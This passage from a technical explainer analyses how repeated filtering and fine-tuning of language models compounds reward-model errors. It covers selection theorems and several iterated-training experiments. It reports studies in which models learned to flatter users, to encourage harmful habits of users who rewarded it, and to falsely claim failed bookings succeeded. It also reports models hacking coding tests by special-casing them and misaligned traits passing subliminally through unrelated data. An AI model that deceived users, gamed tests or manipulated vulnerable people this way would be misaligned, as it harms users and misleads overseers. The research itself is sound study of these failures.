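Applying a one-round curve to many rounds assumes that the curve still holds after fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues measured the curve by drawing up to 60,000 replies from one unchanged model. If fine-tuning were exact, a model after six rounds of best-of-4 would give the same replies as best-of-4,096. Real fine-tuning produces a somewhat different model, which may follow a different curve.

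They also measured reinforcement learning with PPO, where the model moves away from its starting point step by step, and the gain in gold score followed d × (a − b ln d) instead. The gold score took more KL divergence to rise and to fall than with best-of-n. When they compared the methods at equal scores, the curves looked more alike, although PPO eventually reached a higher peak. Repeated filtering resembles best-of-n in that each round searches close to the current model, and PPO in that the model keeps moving from round to round. Quality could therefore peak at quite a different round from the one in the table. It is safer to rely on the general pattern of a quick rise, a long flat stretch and then a decline that doesn't show in the score.

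### How a shared error spreads

Suppose 5% of the base model's replies are flattering, and the reward model overrates flattery so much that these replies pass the filter twice as often as others. The ratio of flattering to other replies starts at 1 to 19 and doubles each round. The share of flattering replies therefore rises to 9.5% after one round, then to 17%, 30%, 46% and 63% after the next four.

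The first round adds only 4.5 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook or accept. The fifth adds 17 points, even with the same filter and reward model. Text error doesn't build up like this, because it mostly disappears after each round of training.

The share of flattering replies roughly doubles each round if the new model's replies vary in score, for reasons other than flattery, as much as the old model's did. If the new model instead copies the kept replies exactly, the remaining ordinary replies also have unusually high scores, so flattery gives less of an advantage. For example, suppose scores are normally distributed, flattery adds half a standard deviation, and the developer keeps the top tenth each round. The share of flattering replies then reaches 10% after one round and 31% after five. This is much slower than repeated doubling, but flattering replies still eventually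 make up most of the output.

The effect of repeated rounds depends heavily on the selection rule. If 20% of flattering replies and 10% of other replies exceed a fixed threshold, then after one round of exact fine-tuning, all the new model's replies exceed it. The second round filters nothing out, so the flattering share stays at 9.5% from then on. A fixed threshold can apply at most ln(1/initial pass rate) nats of selection in total, which is 2.25 nats in this case. Real fine-tuning is inexact, so some new replies would still fail, and the selection would fade over several rounds instead of ending after one.

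Best-of-n and top-fraction rules keep rejecting replies in every round, even if the replies have become equally good. A developer who keeps the top tenth rejects nine replies in ten in the tenth round, just as in the first. By then, the remaining differences in score may be only reward-model errors. Adding a minimum score to best-of-n doesn't prevent this, because the minimum has no effect once every winner clears it. ReST also keeps rejecting replies because its thresholds rise.

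A fixed threshold stops the improvement as well as the damage. It suits tasks where the developer can define "good enough" in advance, for example as passing a set of tests. It is harder to set for conversation, where scores have no fixed meaning.

### What theorems about repeated selection show

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a softer kind of selection. They had in mind image generators such as Midjourney, which shows users four images and lets them pick one to enlarge. The enlarged images end up in datasets that later models may train on. In each round of their setup, the generator produces K outputs, and a user picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's score. With K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The next generator trains on the picks.

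When K is large, one round multiplies the probability of each output by e^r and rescales the total to one. After T rounds, the factor is e^(Tr). An output that scores one point higher than another gains a factor of 2.7 over it in one round and 148 in five. The steady doubling in the flattery example corresponds to a score bonus of 0.69 points.

Ferbach and colleagues point out that T rounds give exactly the same model as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/T. Each extra round therefore has the same effect as weakening this penalty, even though the developer never explicitly set one.

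Their main results describe what happens if the loop continues without any outside data:

- The average of e^r rises every round, by at least (K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / (highest possible e^r).
- The average approaches the highest possible value, and the variance shrinks to zero.
- The generator converges to the base model restricted to its highest-scoring outputs, in their original proportions.

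The first result is why progress slows down. Selection depends on differences in score between outputs, so there is less room for improvement as those differences disappear.

The proofs assume that outputs are scored the same way in every round, that scores have an upper limit, and that the base model sometimes produces outputs near that limit. For the third result, the base model must give the highest-scoring outputs themselves a positive probability. The proofs also assume that the generator can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proved that repeated best-of-n also converges, to a model that no other model can beat on score more than half the time. Such a model gives only top-scoring outputs.

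The theorem by Ferbach and colleagues applies to whatever score determines the picks, not only to the human preferences in their paper's title. If a reward model makes the picks, the loop maximizes the model's errors as well. Their experiments with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, show how this can happen. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the score was a classifier's confidence that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator came to produce almost only aeroplanes, as intended. They then used the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This score isn't tied to any particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became steadily more uneven.

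### When the score rises but quality falls

A simple formula shows what a round does to true quality. Let w be the factor by which the filter makes an output more or less common. Its average over the current model's outputs is 1. The average quality v of the kept outputs is the average of v × w, so

change in average quality = average of (v × w) − average of v = covariance of v and w

This holds for any filter if fine-tuning is exact. Quality rises as long as better outputs are more likely to pass, and it peaks when that relationship disappears. The covariance between quality and passing the filter is measured over the current model's outputs, so it can turn negative in round 5 even with the same reward model that worked well in round 1. By then, the filter may have removed the obviously bad outputs that the reward model detected reliably.

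Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, used covariance to study sabotage. They imagined a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's service, so that the rival trains on them. Some fraction of the picks then follow a malicious score instead of the users' real preferences. Wei and Zhang proved that the users' average reward still rises if the malicious score is positively correlated with the users' reward. If the correlation is negative, the average reward can fall.

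One experiment used CIFAR-10 and simulated users who preferred the ten classes in a fixed order. In each round the generator produced 50,000 images and the filter kept 25,000. When an attacker chose which 20% of the preference labels to reverse, the generator drifted towards the classes that users liked least, and the average reward fell steadily. Reversing 20% of the labels at random did much less harm, although the results varied a lot between runs. An accidental flaw in a reward model could resemble either case. Random mistakes mostly weaken the selection, while a consistent mistake, such as overrating flattery, makes it favour the wrong outputs.

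### What outside data changes

A developer can limit the drift by mixing other data into every round. Let α be the share of training data that comes from the base model or from the data it was trained to match, with filtered outputs making up the rest. Ferbach and colleagues proved that if α is greater than (K − 1)/K, then the KL divergence from the base model never exceeds

ln(α / (1 − K(1 − α)))

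no matter how many rounds the developer runs. The score still ends up higher than the base model's.

The proof uses M, the largest factor by which any output has become more common than it was in the base model. Filtering multiplies M by at most K, and after mixing in base-model data the new factor is at most α + (1 − α)KM. If K(1 − α) is less than 1, M never exceeds α / (1 − K(1 − α)). With K = 4 and 80% base-model data (α = 0.8), M is at most 4 and the divergence is at most 1.39 nats. With 90% (α = 0.9), the limits are 1.5 and 0.41 nats.

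The same proof works if K is replaced by n for ordinary best-of-n, or by 1/q for the top-fraction rule. Best-of-4 therefore needs more than 75% base-model data, and keeping the top tenth needs more than 90%. Few developers would use that much, because they would lose so much of the benefit of filtering.

Smaller shares still help. Return to the example in which flattery doubles its odds every round, and suppose that half of each training set comes from the base model, where 5% of replies are flattering. If s is the current share of flattering replies, the next is

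0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 2s/(1 + s)

This levels off at 17%, whereas it would approach 100% without the base-model data. With only 10% base-model data, it levels off at 81%. Under best-of-4, using half base-model data would do less to limit the effect of selection at the extremes, and repeated rounds would eventually put about 46% of the model's probability on the very highest-scoring replies.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extended these results to users who disagree with one another. They found that with no outside data, an arbitrarily small error in the score can completely change which kinds of answer remain. For example, if one kind of answer scores 1.00 and another 1.01, only the second is left after enough rounds, but an error that lowers its score by 0.02 would leave only the first.

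This result concerns the limit after infinitely many rounds, so it may matter little for a developer who runs five. With soft selection, a score advantage of 0.01 raises the odds of the higher-scoring kind by only 5% over five rounds. Best-of-n is much more sensitive to small advantages, because it uses only the order of the scores. If the two kinds are equally common and all outputs of the same kind get the same score, a single round of best-of-4 raises the share of the higher-scoring kind from 50% to 94%, however small its lead.

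Outside data removes this instability when its share is large enough. With K = 4 and 80% outside data, Zhao and colleagues' formula implies that score errors of up to 0.1 points change the model's probability for any set of outputs by at most 10 percentage points. When K is finite and the share of outside data is at or below (K − 1)/K, they could not prove that the loop converges.

Outside data also can't correct a bad score. When Wei and Zhang mixed real images into the sabotaged training sets, the generator stayed closer to the real mix of classes, but it did not move towards the classes that users preferred.

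### How real loops differ from the calculation

The n^T and q^T results, and the comparison with single-round overoptimization, depend on exact imitation, an unchanged reward model, no anchor to the base model, and the same prompts in every round. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice, and departures from them don't all shift the results in the same direction.

Models usually imitate the filtered data imperfectly, which makes the selection weaker than n^T. In one experiment by Sessa and colleagues, models trained only to imitate best-of-8 winners ranked lower than models whose training included the policy-gradient term. If each round closed only half the gap between the current model and the filtered data, flattery would reach 27% after five rounds instead of 63%, but it would still rise towards 100% with more rounds. Imperfect copying also loses much of the text error, which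 exact imitation would preserve by reproducing the particular replies that had it. The score would then rise less than the table predicts, but shared errors would not fall by an equivalent amount.

A model trained repeatedly on a small set of winners may also become less varied than the winners themselves, and it can lose rare but useful kinds of reply because none were in the sample. It may also generalize from the winners and flatter users in ways the base model never did. The reward model was trained on few comparisons of such replies, so its errors on them could be larger, and true quality might peak earlier than expected from the one-round curve.

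If the developer retrains the reward model between rounds, the effects of selection no longer multiply as neatly from one round to the next. A reply selected because of one reward model's mistake may be filtered out under the next, so quality can keep rising for longer. This benefit depends on the reward models making different mistakes. If both overrate flattery by the same amount, the share of flattering replies grows as before.

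In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied a related case in which each pick follows one of two fixed scores, chosen at random. They proved that under certain conditions the model keeps producing outputs that suit each score, instead of converging on one kind. If the scores are used equally often, and each is about three points lower for the other's top outputs than for its own, each kind's long-run share lies between 47% and 53%. The proof assumes that the two scores favour clearly different outputs, and choosing between them at random doesn't protect against a flaw they share.

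A fixed reward model can support only a limited amount of selection, however the developer divides it into rounds. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, ten times as many comparisons support fewer than two extra rounds of best-of-4, and less than one if the developer counts only the gain their method guarantees. Adding rounds is much easier than collecting that many more comparisons, so a project could exceed the limit without noticing.

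Anchoring training to the base model, for example by mixing in outside data or adding a KL penalty, slows the drift and may cap it, but also reduces the gains. Yang and colleagues also analysed a version of repeated best-of-n that, after each round, averages the log-probabilities of the selected replies with those of the current model and the original one. With suitable weights, it converges to a compromise between a high win rate and staying close to the original model.

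Even if each round's fine-tuning restarts from the base model, drift can still pass from one version to the next through the training data. Restarting helps only to the extent that fine-tuning leaves some of the base model's behaviour in place.

The assumption that prompts stay the same is the least realistic one for a deployed service. The proofs treat each prompt separately, as if every round drew fresh replies to the same list. A developer who filters a whole log also selects among prompts, which favors easy conversations. Users will send the usual mix again next month, so part of each round's selection goes toward picking the same kinds of easy conversations rather than better replies. On real traffic, q^T therefore tends to overstate how far the replies move.

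The prompts can also change in response to the model, which may speed up the build-up. If a model copies the style of earlier turns, as Meta's character model did with emojis, flattery in one version could lead to more flattery in the next, even if the filter is unbiased. Users who dislike the flattery may leave, so later prompts and reactions would come mainly from people who enjoy it.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, model the public as a second filter on outputs that the model's owner has already selected. They prove that repeated Bradley–Terry selection cannot simultaneously preserve diversity, give the owner and the public equal influence, and make the outcome independent of the starting model. For a chat service, the long-run result can therefore depend on the reward model, on early versions, and on which users stayed. The calculation for a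 fixed list of prompts leaves out the last two.

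## Experiments that repeated the loop

The calculation for repeated rounds predicts that true quality will rise quickly, level off and then fall, while the score keeps rising. Testing this requires several rounds and a measure of quality that the filter doesn't use. Few experiments have both, and most of those use a yes-or-no judge instead of a reward-model score.

### Two rounds of translation

Gulcehre and colleagues ran an early test in 2023 with ReST, which samples a large pool of translations and fine-tunes on it several times, each time with a higher reward-score threshold. Their German–English model started with an average reward-model score of 70.9 out of 100. Four fine-tuning steps on the first pool raised this to 77.8. The improved model then generated a second pool, and three more steps raised the score to 83.1. On English web text translated into Chinese, the second pool added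 only 0.8 points.

These scores are for sentences outside the training set, so the model had not just memorized its examples. But the models ranked differently in human ratings. Raters saw a source sentence with two translations, one from the starting model and one from a ReST model, and scored each from 0 to 6. Every ReST model beat the starting model, but the ratings favoured one pool over two, even though the second pool raised the reward-model score further. Meta later saw the same kind of split with version 12 of its character model. The evidence that the second pool did harm is indirect, because the raters compared each ReST model only with the starting model.

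Gulcehre and colleagues think the reward model became less accurate as the translation model moved away from its starting point. They also found that repeating a sentence sometimes raised a translation's score. Scores varied much more among translations that people rated 3 or below than among better ones, perhaps because the reward model had learned mostly from good translations. This wide spread is dangerous for a filter because it lets some bad translations score very highly.

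They suggested retraining the reward model on human ratings of the latest outputs but did not try it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later simulated repeated retraining and found that overoptimization shrank over successive rounds, with improvements levelling off after three iterations.

ReST had also outscored PPO, the online method, by about six points, even though PPO used 24 million samples to ReST's 16 million. PPO lost nearly 8 points on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. Gulcehre and colleagues took this as a possible sign that PPO was exploiting the reward model. ReST's BLEU did not change, which is reassuring, but it also means that a large rise in reward-model score brought no gain on this separate measure. The comparison used only one PPO setup, so it is weak evidence about online methods in general.

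In another test, picking the best of fewer than ten translations from the strongest ReST model gave the same score as picking the best of 200 from the starting model. As a rough estimate, if the effects of training and selection multiply, as they do in theory, the training was equivalent to picking the best of at least 20 translations from the starting model.

### Later rounds with a correctness check

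Repeated rounds can also cause problems when the filter is accurate. In ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues kept only solutions that reached the known answer or passed the test cases, so there was no learned score to exploit. They trained Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and, separately, on 2,342 programming problems from APPS.

Later rounds helped a little on mathematics. The larger model solved 41% of new problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. To test whether the gain came from the extra rounds or just the extra data, the researchers ran a single round with three times as many solutions per problem, which reached 40.3%. Repeating the loop seems to have added something, but the gap is small and they ran each experiment only once. In another test, training on 4,000 questions gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000, which they attributed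 to random variation.

On programming, most of the gain came in the first round. The second round lowered performance on new APPS problems and on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, even though performance on the training problems kept rising with each round. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has only about a third as many training problems as MATH.

A developer could catch this failure by running the same test cases on new problems. With ReST, the equivalent check of scoring new sentences would not have revealed the problem, because that score went up.

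In the programming experiments, continuing from the previous round's model instead of restarting from the base model gave similar results on APPS but much worse results on HumanEval. Some of the damage from repeated training can therefore build up in the parameters, and restarting removes it even if the filter stays the same.

A solution can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In early experiments, the researchers tried STaR's step of giving the model the answers to problems it had failed. This produced many more of these flawed solutions, so they left the step out.

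### A filter that is slightly wrong

Most filters are less reliable than an answer check. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out what happens when a yes-or-no verifier has a consistent bias. They used linear regression, where the aim is to estimate the unknown coefficients θ* in

y = xᵀθ* + noise

In each round, the current model generates values of y for chosen inputs x. The verifier has its own idea of the coefficients, θ_c, and accepts a point only if

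|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

where r sets how strict it is and σ_c allows for noise. The next model learns only from the accepted points. Yi and colleagues proved that repeated rounds take the model to θ_c, even if θ* is somewhere else. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model gets there but not where it ends up.

Suppose there is only one coefficient. The true value is 10, the verifier's value is 11, and a first model trained on very little data estimates 6. Repeated rounds move the estimate from 6 towards 11. The error falls from 4 to 0 as the estimate reaches 10, then grows to 1. If the first estimate had been 14, the error would have fallen from 4 to 1 and stayed there. If it had been 10.5, every round would have made it worse. So whether repetition helps depends on how good the model already is compared with the verifier.

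Like a fixed threshold, this kind of filter has a stopping point, because it accepts any output close enough to what the verifier judges correct.

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it on its own outputs for 40 rounds. With a verifier, its digits eventually looked about as good as those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without one, the images deteriorated badly and lost their variety. The researchers report that experiments with a 135-million-parameter language model on a summarization task also agreed with the theory.

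### Nightly training for up to a year

The longest experiments are in *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), which fine-tuned small language models every night on that day's accepted attempts. Its 127 runs lasted from 14 days to a year.

Most runs used a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day the model attempted 30 shopping requests, a simulated user reacted to each attempt, and a judge decided which attempts to accept. Overnight, training updated a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, using the 150 most recent examples. The model started the next day with the updated adapter, so each night was one round of the loop. A regular exam on 50 tasks kept out of training measured the model's average reward on a scale from 0 to 100.

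The first experiment compared different judges. The table gives the average score on day 14, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Day-14 score |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own reward was at least half the maximum | 63.2 ± 0.2 |
| Stated verdict | The simulated user's reaction was clear approval | 41.6 ± 23.1 |
| Self-judgment | The model reviewed its own attempt | 27.0 ± 11.9 |
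| Self-judgment with user comments | The model also saw what the user said | 23.1 ± 17.0 |
| No learning | None | 14.2 ± 2.2 |

The self-judged runs did well at first, averaging 55 by day 7, not far below the 62 of the true-outcome runs. Over the next week they lost most of that gain. Their remaining lead over no learning was not statistically significant, with only four or five runs per judge.

Kongsilp then let five runs using self-judgment with user comments continue for a year. They peaked at an average score of 52 around day 6, fell back to their starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. Three of the five ended at zero. A single true-outcome run scored 64 on day 14, and none of its later scores fell below 55.

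New training may have overwritten what the adapter had learned. To test this, Kongsilp tried four adapter designs, including two that froze older parts and added new ones. All four still declined, from between 46 and 53 on day 7 to between 26 and 38 on day 14.

#### How a few wrong examples ended a run

Kongsilp also trained a separate model to judge attempts from the user's reaction. It stayed fixed during each run, so the learner could not change how it was judged. Its second version faced simulated users who were often polite about failure, and three of its five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each of those three had trained that night on one to three failed attempts that the judge had accepted. In one attempt, the user asked for men's loafers and the model bought nothing. The user replied "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and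 the judge gave the attempt its top rating.

The third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. In recorded reactions, this check cut the share of polite complaints and give-ups counted as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of its five runs reached 53 to 60 by day 14. The fifth fell to zero after training on a single misclassified reaction on the first night.

In 97 of the 14-day runs, a larger share of failures among the accepted attempts tended to go with a lower final score (rank correlation −0.81). Kongsilp points out that this figure is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures for the judge to accept. The true-outcome runs, which accepted no failures and all scored highly, also strengthen the correlation, which is −0.61 without them. Among the self-judgment runs alone, the share of failures only weakly separates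 good runs from bad ones.

The first night is better evidence, because every run starts at about the same level. Of 20 runs that used the separate judge, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the remaining 13, one accepted no attempts and ended at 6, and the other 12 ended at 28 or above.

This extreme sensitivity probably comes from the task. The model learned little except to complete a purchase. It bought something in 19% of exam tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks with the true-outcome judge, but the purchases were no better. Training on an attempt that ends without a purchase teaches the model the opposite habit, and a single such attempt could make up most of a night's new data. One bad reply among 100,000 would not have this effect on a chat model, but an error shared by thousands of replies might.

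#### When correct examples were not enough

The third version's four surviving runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14, 36 to 44 on day 30, and 9 to 22 on day 60, while the true-outcome runs were still at about 62. Between 2% and 10% of the surviving runs' accepted attempts were failures, so their training data had stayed mostly correct.

One difference was that the separate judge accepted about two attempts a day, while the true-outcome judge accepted about 20. Kongsilp did not establish whether this caused the decline, and suggests testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two accepted attempts a day. Repetition may have contributed. Each night's training covered the most recent 40 to 50 accepted attempts, so at two a day the model trained on each one for about three weeks, compared with about two days in the true-outcome runs.

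A final experiment used τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark. The simulated customer could not see whether the agent had made the right changes in the company's database. The separate judge correctly recognized when customers expressed thanks, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 23% to 4%.

With the true-outcome judge, the same model's overall success rate also fell, from 23% to 13%. Nearly three quarters of its accepted conversations were about airline bookings, where it already succeeded most often. Its success rate on those tasks rose from 28% to 35%, while its success rate on telecom tasks, which the loop did not include, fell from 32% to 10%. Even a filter that makes no mistakes will favour what the model already does well, because it keeps only successes. However, each combination of judge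 and model size had only three runs, and the tests were small.

All these results come from very small models and simulated users. Kongsilp designed the shop's users and built the third version of the judge after seeing how those users had fooled the second. The judges gave yes-or-no decisions, so the experiments can't show a reward-model score rising while quality falls. Larger models may judge their own outputs better, and a few examples may be less likely to disrupt their training.

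### Learning from what users say

Training on real people's reactions can work over several rounds. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had crowd workers play a game with an 8-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The worker described three to five target shapes out of ten, and the model tried to select them over several turns. After each round, the original model labelled each action as a success or a failure based on the messages the worker sent after it. The researchers then fine-tuned only on the successes.

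Over six rounds of about 330 games each, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%. The filter did not use game outcomes, so the win rate is a separate measure of quality. It may have helped that workers knew which shapes were the targets, that the judge never changed, and that the model was trained from scratch each round on the data from all rounds so far. The 82% is for the best of six variants, the only one that continued past the third round.

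Users can also reward harmful or false responses. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one scenario, users described a harmful habit they wanted to continue and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, and users gave the chatbot poor ratings when it told them so. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the habits and to claim that bookings had succeeded.

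Williams and colleagues began with a version of expert iteration that fine-tuned the current model only on the top-rated conversations, which is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They switched to KTO for the main experiments because it gave similar results but converged faster and more reliably. KTO trains on both good and bad examples, which in each round were the top and bottom sixteenths of conversations by rating. The paper gives no separate figures for the earlier method, so it is unclear how much more slowly the harmful behaviour developed under it.

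A model with safety training could change this quickly because the selection compounds across rounds. If fine-tuning copied the kept conversations exactly, three rounds of keeping the top sixteenth would leave only the top one in 4,096.

The harm could also be selective. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits, the model learned to identify those users and behaved normally with the rest. In one variant, it learned to identify them by their favourite colour, the only clue available. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change, even in the most harmful models.

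Adding general safety examples did not help much, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The earlier results on outside data suggest that this share may have been too small. When a filter keeps the top sixteenth, the proof guarantees a limit on drift only if more than about 94% of the data comes from the base model. That proof does not cover KTO or this kind of safety data, but it gives an idea of how strong the selection was.

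Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying and began talking users out of making a booking. In the scenario about harmful habits, the filter removed many of the worst conversations, but the model still learned to encourage users by training on borderline ones that passed.

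### Telling reward-model error from forgetting

A model can get worse over several rounds because the filter selects bad outputs, or because repeated training on a narrow set of good outputs damages other skills. A better reward model would help with the first problem but not the second. Some experiments make it easier than others to tell which problem caused the decline.

| Experiment | What selected the data | Rounds | Separate measure of quality |
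|---|---|---|---|
| Gulcehre and colleagues | Reward-model score | 2 | Human ratings and BLEU |
| Singh and colleagues | Correct answer or passed tests | Up to 3 | New problems and other benchmarks |
| Yi and colleagues, digits | Yes-or-no verifier | 40 | Comparison with a generator trained on all the real images |
| Kongsilp | Several yes-or-no judges | 14 to 365 | True outcome on new tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | Model's reading of users' messages | 6 | Games won |
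| Williams and colleagues | Simulated user ratings | Until ratings levelled off | Harm, mostly as judged by GPT-4o-mini |

The shop experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the judge. The same nightly training stayed effective for a year when the judge used the true outcome, so repetition alone did not cause the decline under self-judgment. Second tries could also have contributed to the decline. The model got a second try when any judge except the true-outcome one rejected an attempt, and successful second tries added preference pairs to the training data. Kongsilp did not test the true-outcome judge with second tries, or self-judgment without them.

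The customer-service experiment is the clearest case of damage without judge error, since the true-outcome judge accepted only successes and the model still lost skills it did not practise. Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming, where their filter checked solutions by running them. Performance on new problems fell while performance on the training problems rose.

Forgetting can't easily explain the results from Williams and colleagues. A model that had lost its safety training would probably have behaved badly with all users, but theirs did so mainly with the users who rewarded it. Forgetting also doesn't fit the translation results well, because a model that was losing its ability to translate should have received lower scores from the reward model.

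The digit experiment shows that filtering can prevent the damage done by unfiltered retraining, but it does not separate the remaining errors by cause. In the picture game, there was no overall decline to explain. Only the translation experiment compared a learned reward-model score with human ratings, and it stopped after two rounds.

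## What the score does not see in the kept outputs

Training on filtered outputs can teach a model something unwanted even when the filter makes no mistakes. The reward model gives each reply a single score, which is used only to decide whether the reply enters training. Fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate the whole reply, with no extra weight on the passages that earned the high score. If the reply includes the model's reasoning, the model learns to reason that way too, even if the filter checked only the final answer.

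Much of this copying is harmless. A habit unrelated to the score is about as common in the kept replies as in the model's others, so training on them leaves its frequency roughly unchanged. A habit can spread if it tends to go with high scores, as flattery does. It can also spread if the kept replies came from a different prompt or model version than the one used in training.

### Honest solutions that taught cheating

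Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, changed the prompt between generation and training. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems together with test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a test might expect the minimum of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. A program could pass such a test only by treating it as a special case, which they counted as a hack. The experiment had three steps:

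1. They generated solutions with a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. With this prompt, 28% of its solutions were hacks.
2. They drew ten solutions to each problem, selected ones that were not hacks, and deleted any hacks that remained. A language model did the judging. Azarbal also checked many solutions by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed.
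3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the 146 remaining solutions, with the hack-encouraging system prompt removed.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before, although it had never trained on a hack. This increase depended on changing the prompt. When the researchers left the system prompt in the training data, hacking became less common, as expected.

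The researchers think the reasoning caused the increase. Half of the kept solutions mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one solution, the model considered working around the incorrect tests but then wrote the correct function. Training on such examples without the system prompt teaches the model to think about passing tests when nobody has asked it to, and on some new problems that thinking leads to a hack.

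Training other OpenAI models on the same solutions partly supported this explanation. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had started with high rates. But in every model, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini can pick up. A more direct test would be to train on the code without the reasoning, which Azarbal and colleagues had not done. They confirmed the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't believe it explains why leading models hack today.

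Meta had earlier deliberately changed the prompt in the same way. For *Llama 2* (2023), it put instructions such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before adversarial requests, then fine-tuned the model on its own safer replies with the instructions removed. Meta kept a new reply only if a safety reward model scored it above the original, because the instructions sometimes made good answers vague.

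A chat service could make this change by accident. Suppose a shop's system prompt tells the model to promote the shop's products. The developer deletes every reply that obviously promotes them and trains on the rest without the system prompt. The remaining replies may still favour the shop's products, and the model would learn to favour them without being instructed to. The developer can avoid the mismatch by storing each reply with the full prompt that produced it and training on both.

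### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader could have found the talk of tests in those solutions, but Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a trait can also pass through data with no visible connection to it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the design. A "teacher" model is told in its system prompt that it loves, for example, owls, and then continues lists of random numbers. A program deletes any continuation that is not a correctly formatted list. A "student", which starts as the same model without the system prompt, trains on the remaining lists and afterwards names owls as its favourite animal more often than a control student does. Cloud and colleagues also used code and written reasoning as training data, and passed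 on misaligned behaviour as well as animal preferences.

The effect generally requires the teacher and student to share a starting model. A simplified calculation suggests why. Let θ be the student's parameters and θ + δ the teacher's, with δ small, and treat the output as a single number. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about g · δ, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. A small training step that reduces this difference moves the student by a positive multiple of (g · δ) g. The part of that movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

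δ · (g · δ) g = (g · δ)²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it no further away. If the two had started from different models, the first step of the calculation would fail.

A system prompt changes the teacher's internal activity rather than its parameters, but the result is similar. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the trait depends largely on a single direction in that activity. Removing this direction while the teacher generated data left the student with almost none of the trait, and adding it without any system prompt led the student to pick up the trait.

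A model trained on its own outputs always shares a starting model with its teacher. In the simplest case they are the same model, so the difference between them, δ, is zero and there is nothing to pass on. But a developer who restarts from the base model every round, as Meta did with its character model, trains the base model on replies from a later version, so δ contains everything earlier rounds changed. In principle, the kept replies could pass on the later version's tendency to flatter even if none of them contains any flattery.

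Experiments in 2026 suggest that this channel is real but unreliable. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, found a weaker one in Gemma 3 4B, and found almost none in Ministral 8B. In the strongest case, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the numbers of a teacher with a trait from ordinary ones, so inspecting the data would not have done much to reveal the trait.

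*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that fine-tuning changed two Llama 3 students very little, even though the training data contained enough signal for the researchers to approximately reconstruct the teacher's prompt.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the model and trains small added matrices. The size of these matrices depends on a setting called the rank. The trait passed most strongly at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student of a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

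A developer who trains all the parameters on varied conversations may therefore be at little risk. It's hard to be sure, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them.

### Traits the model already has

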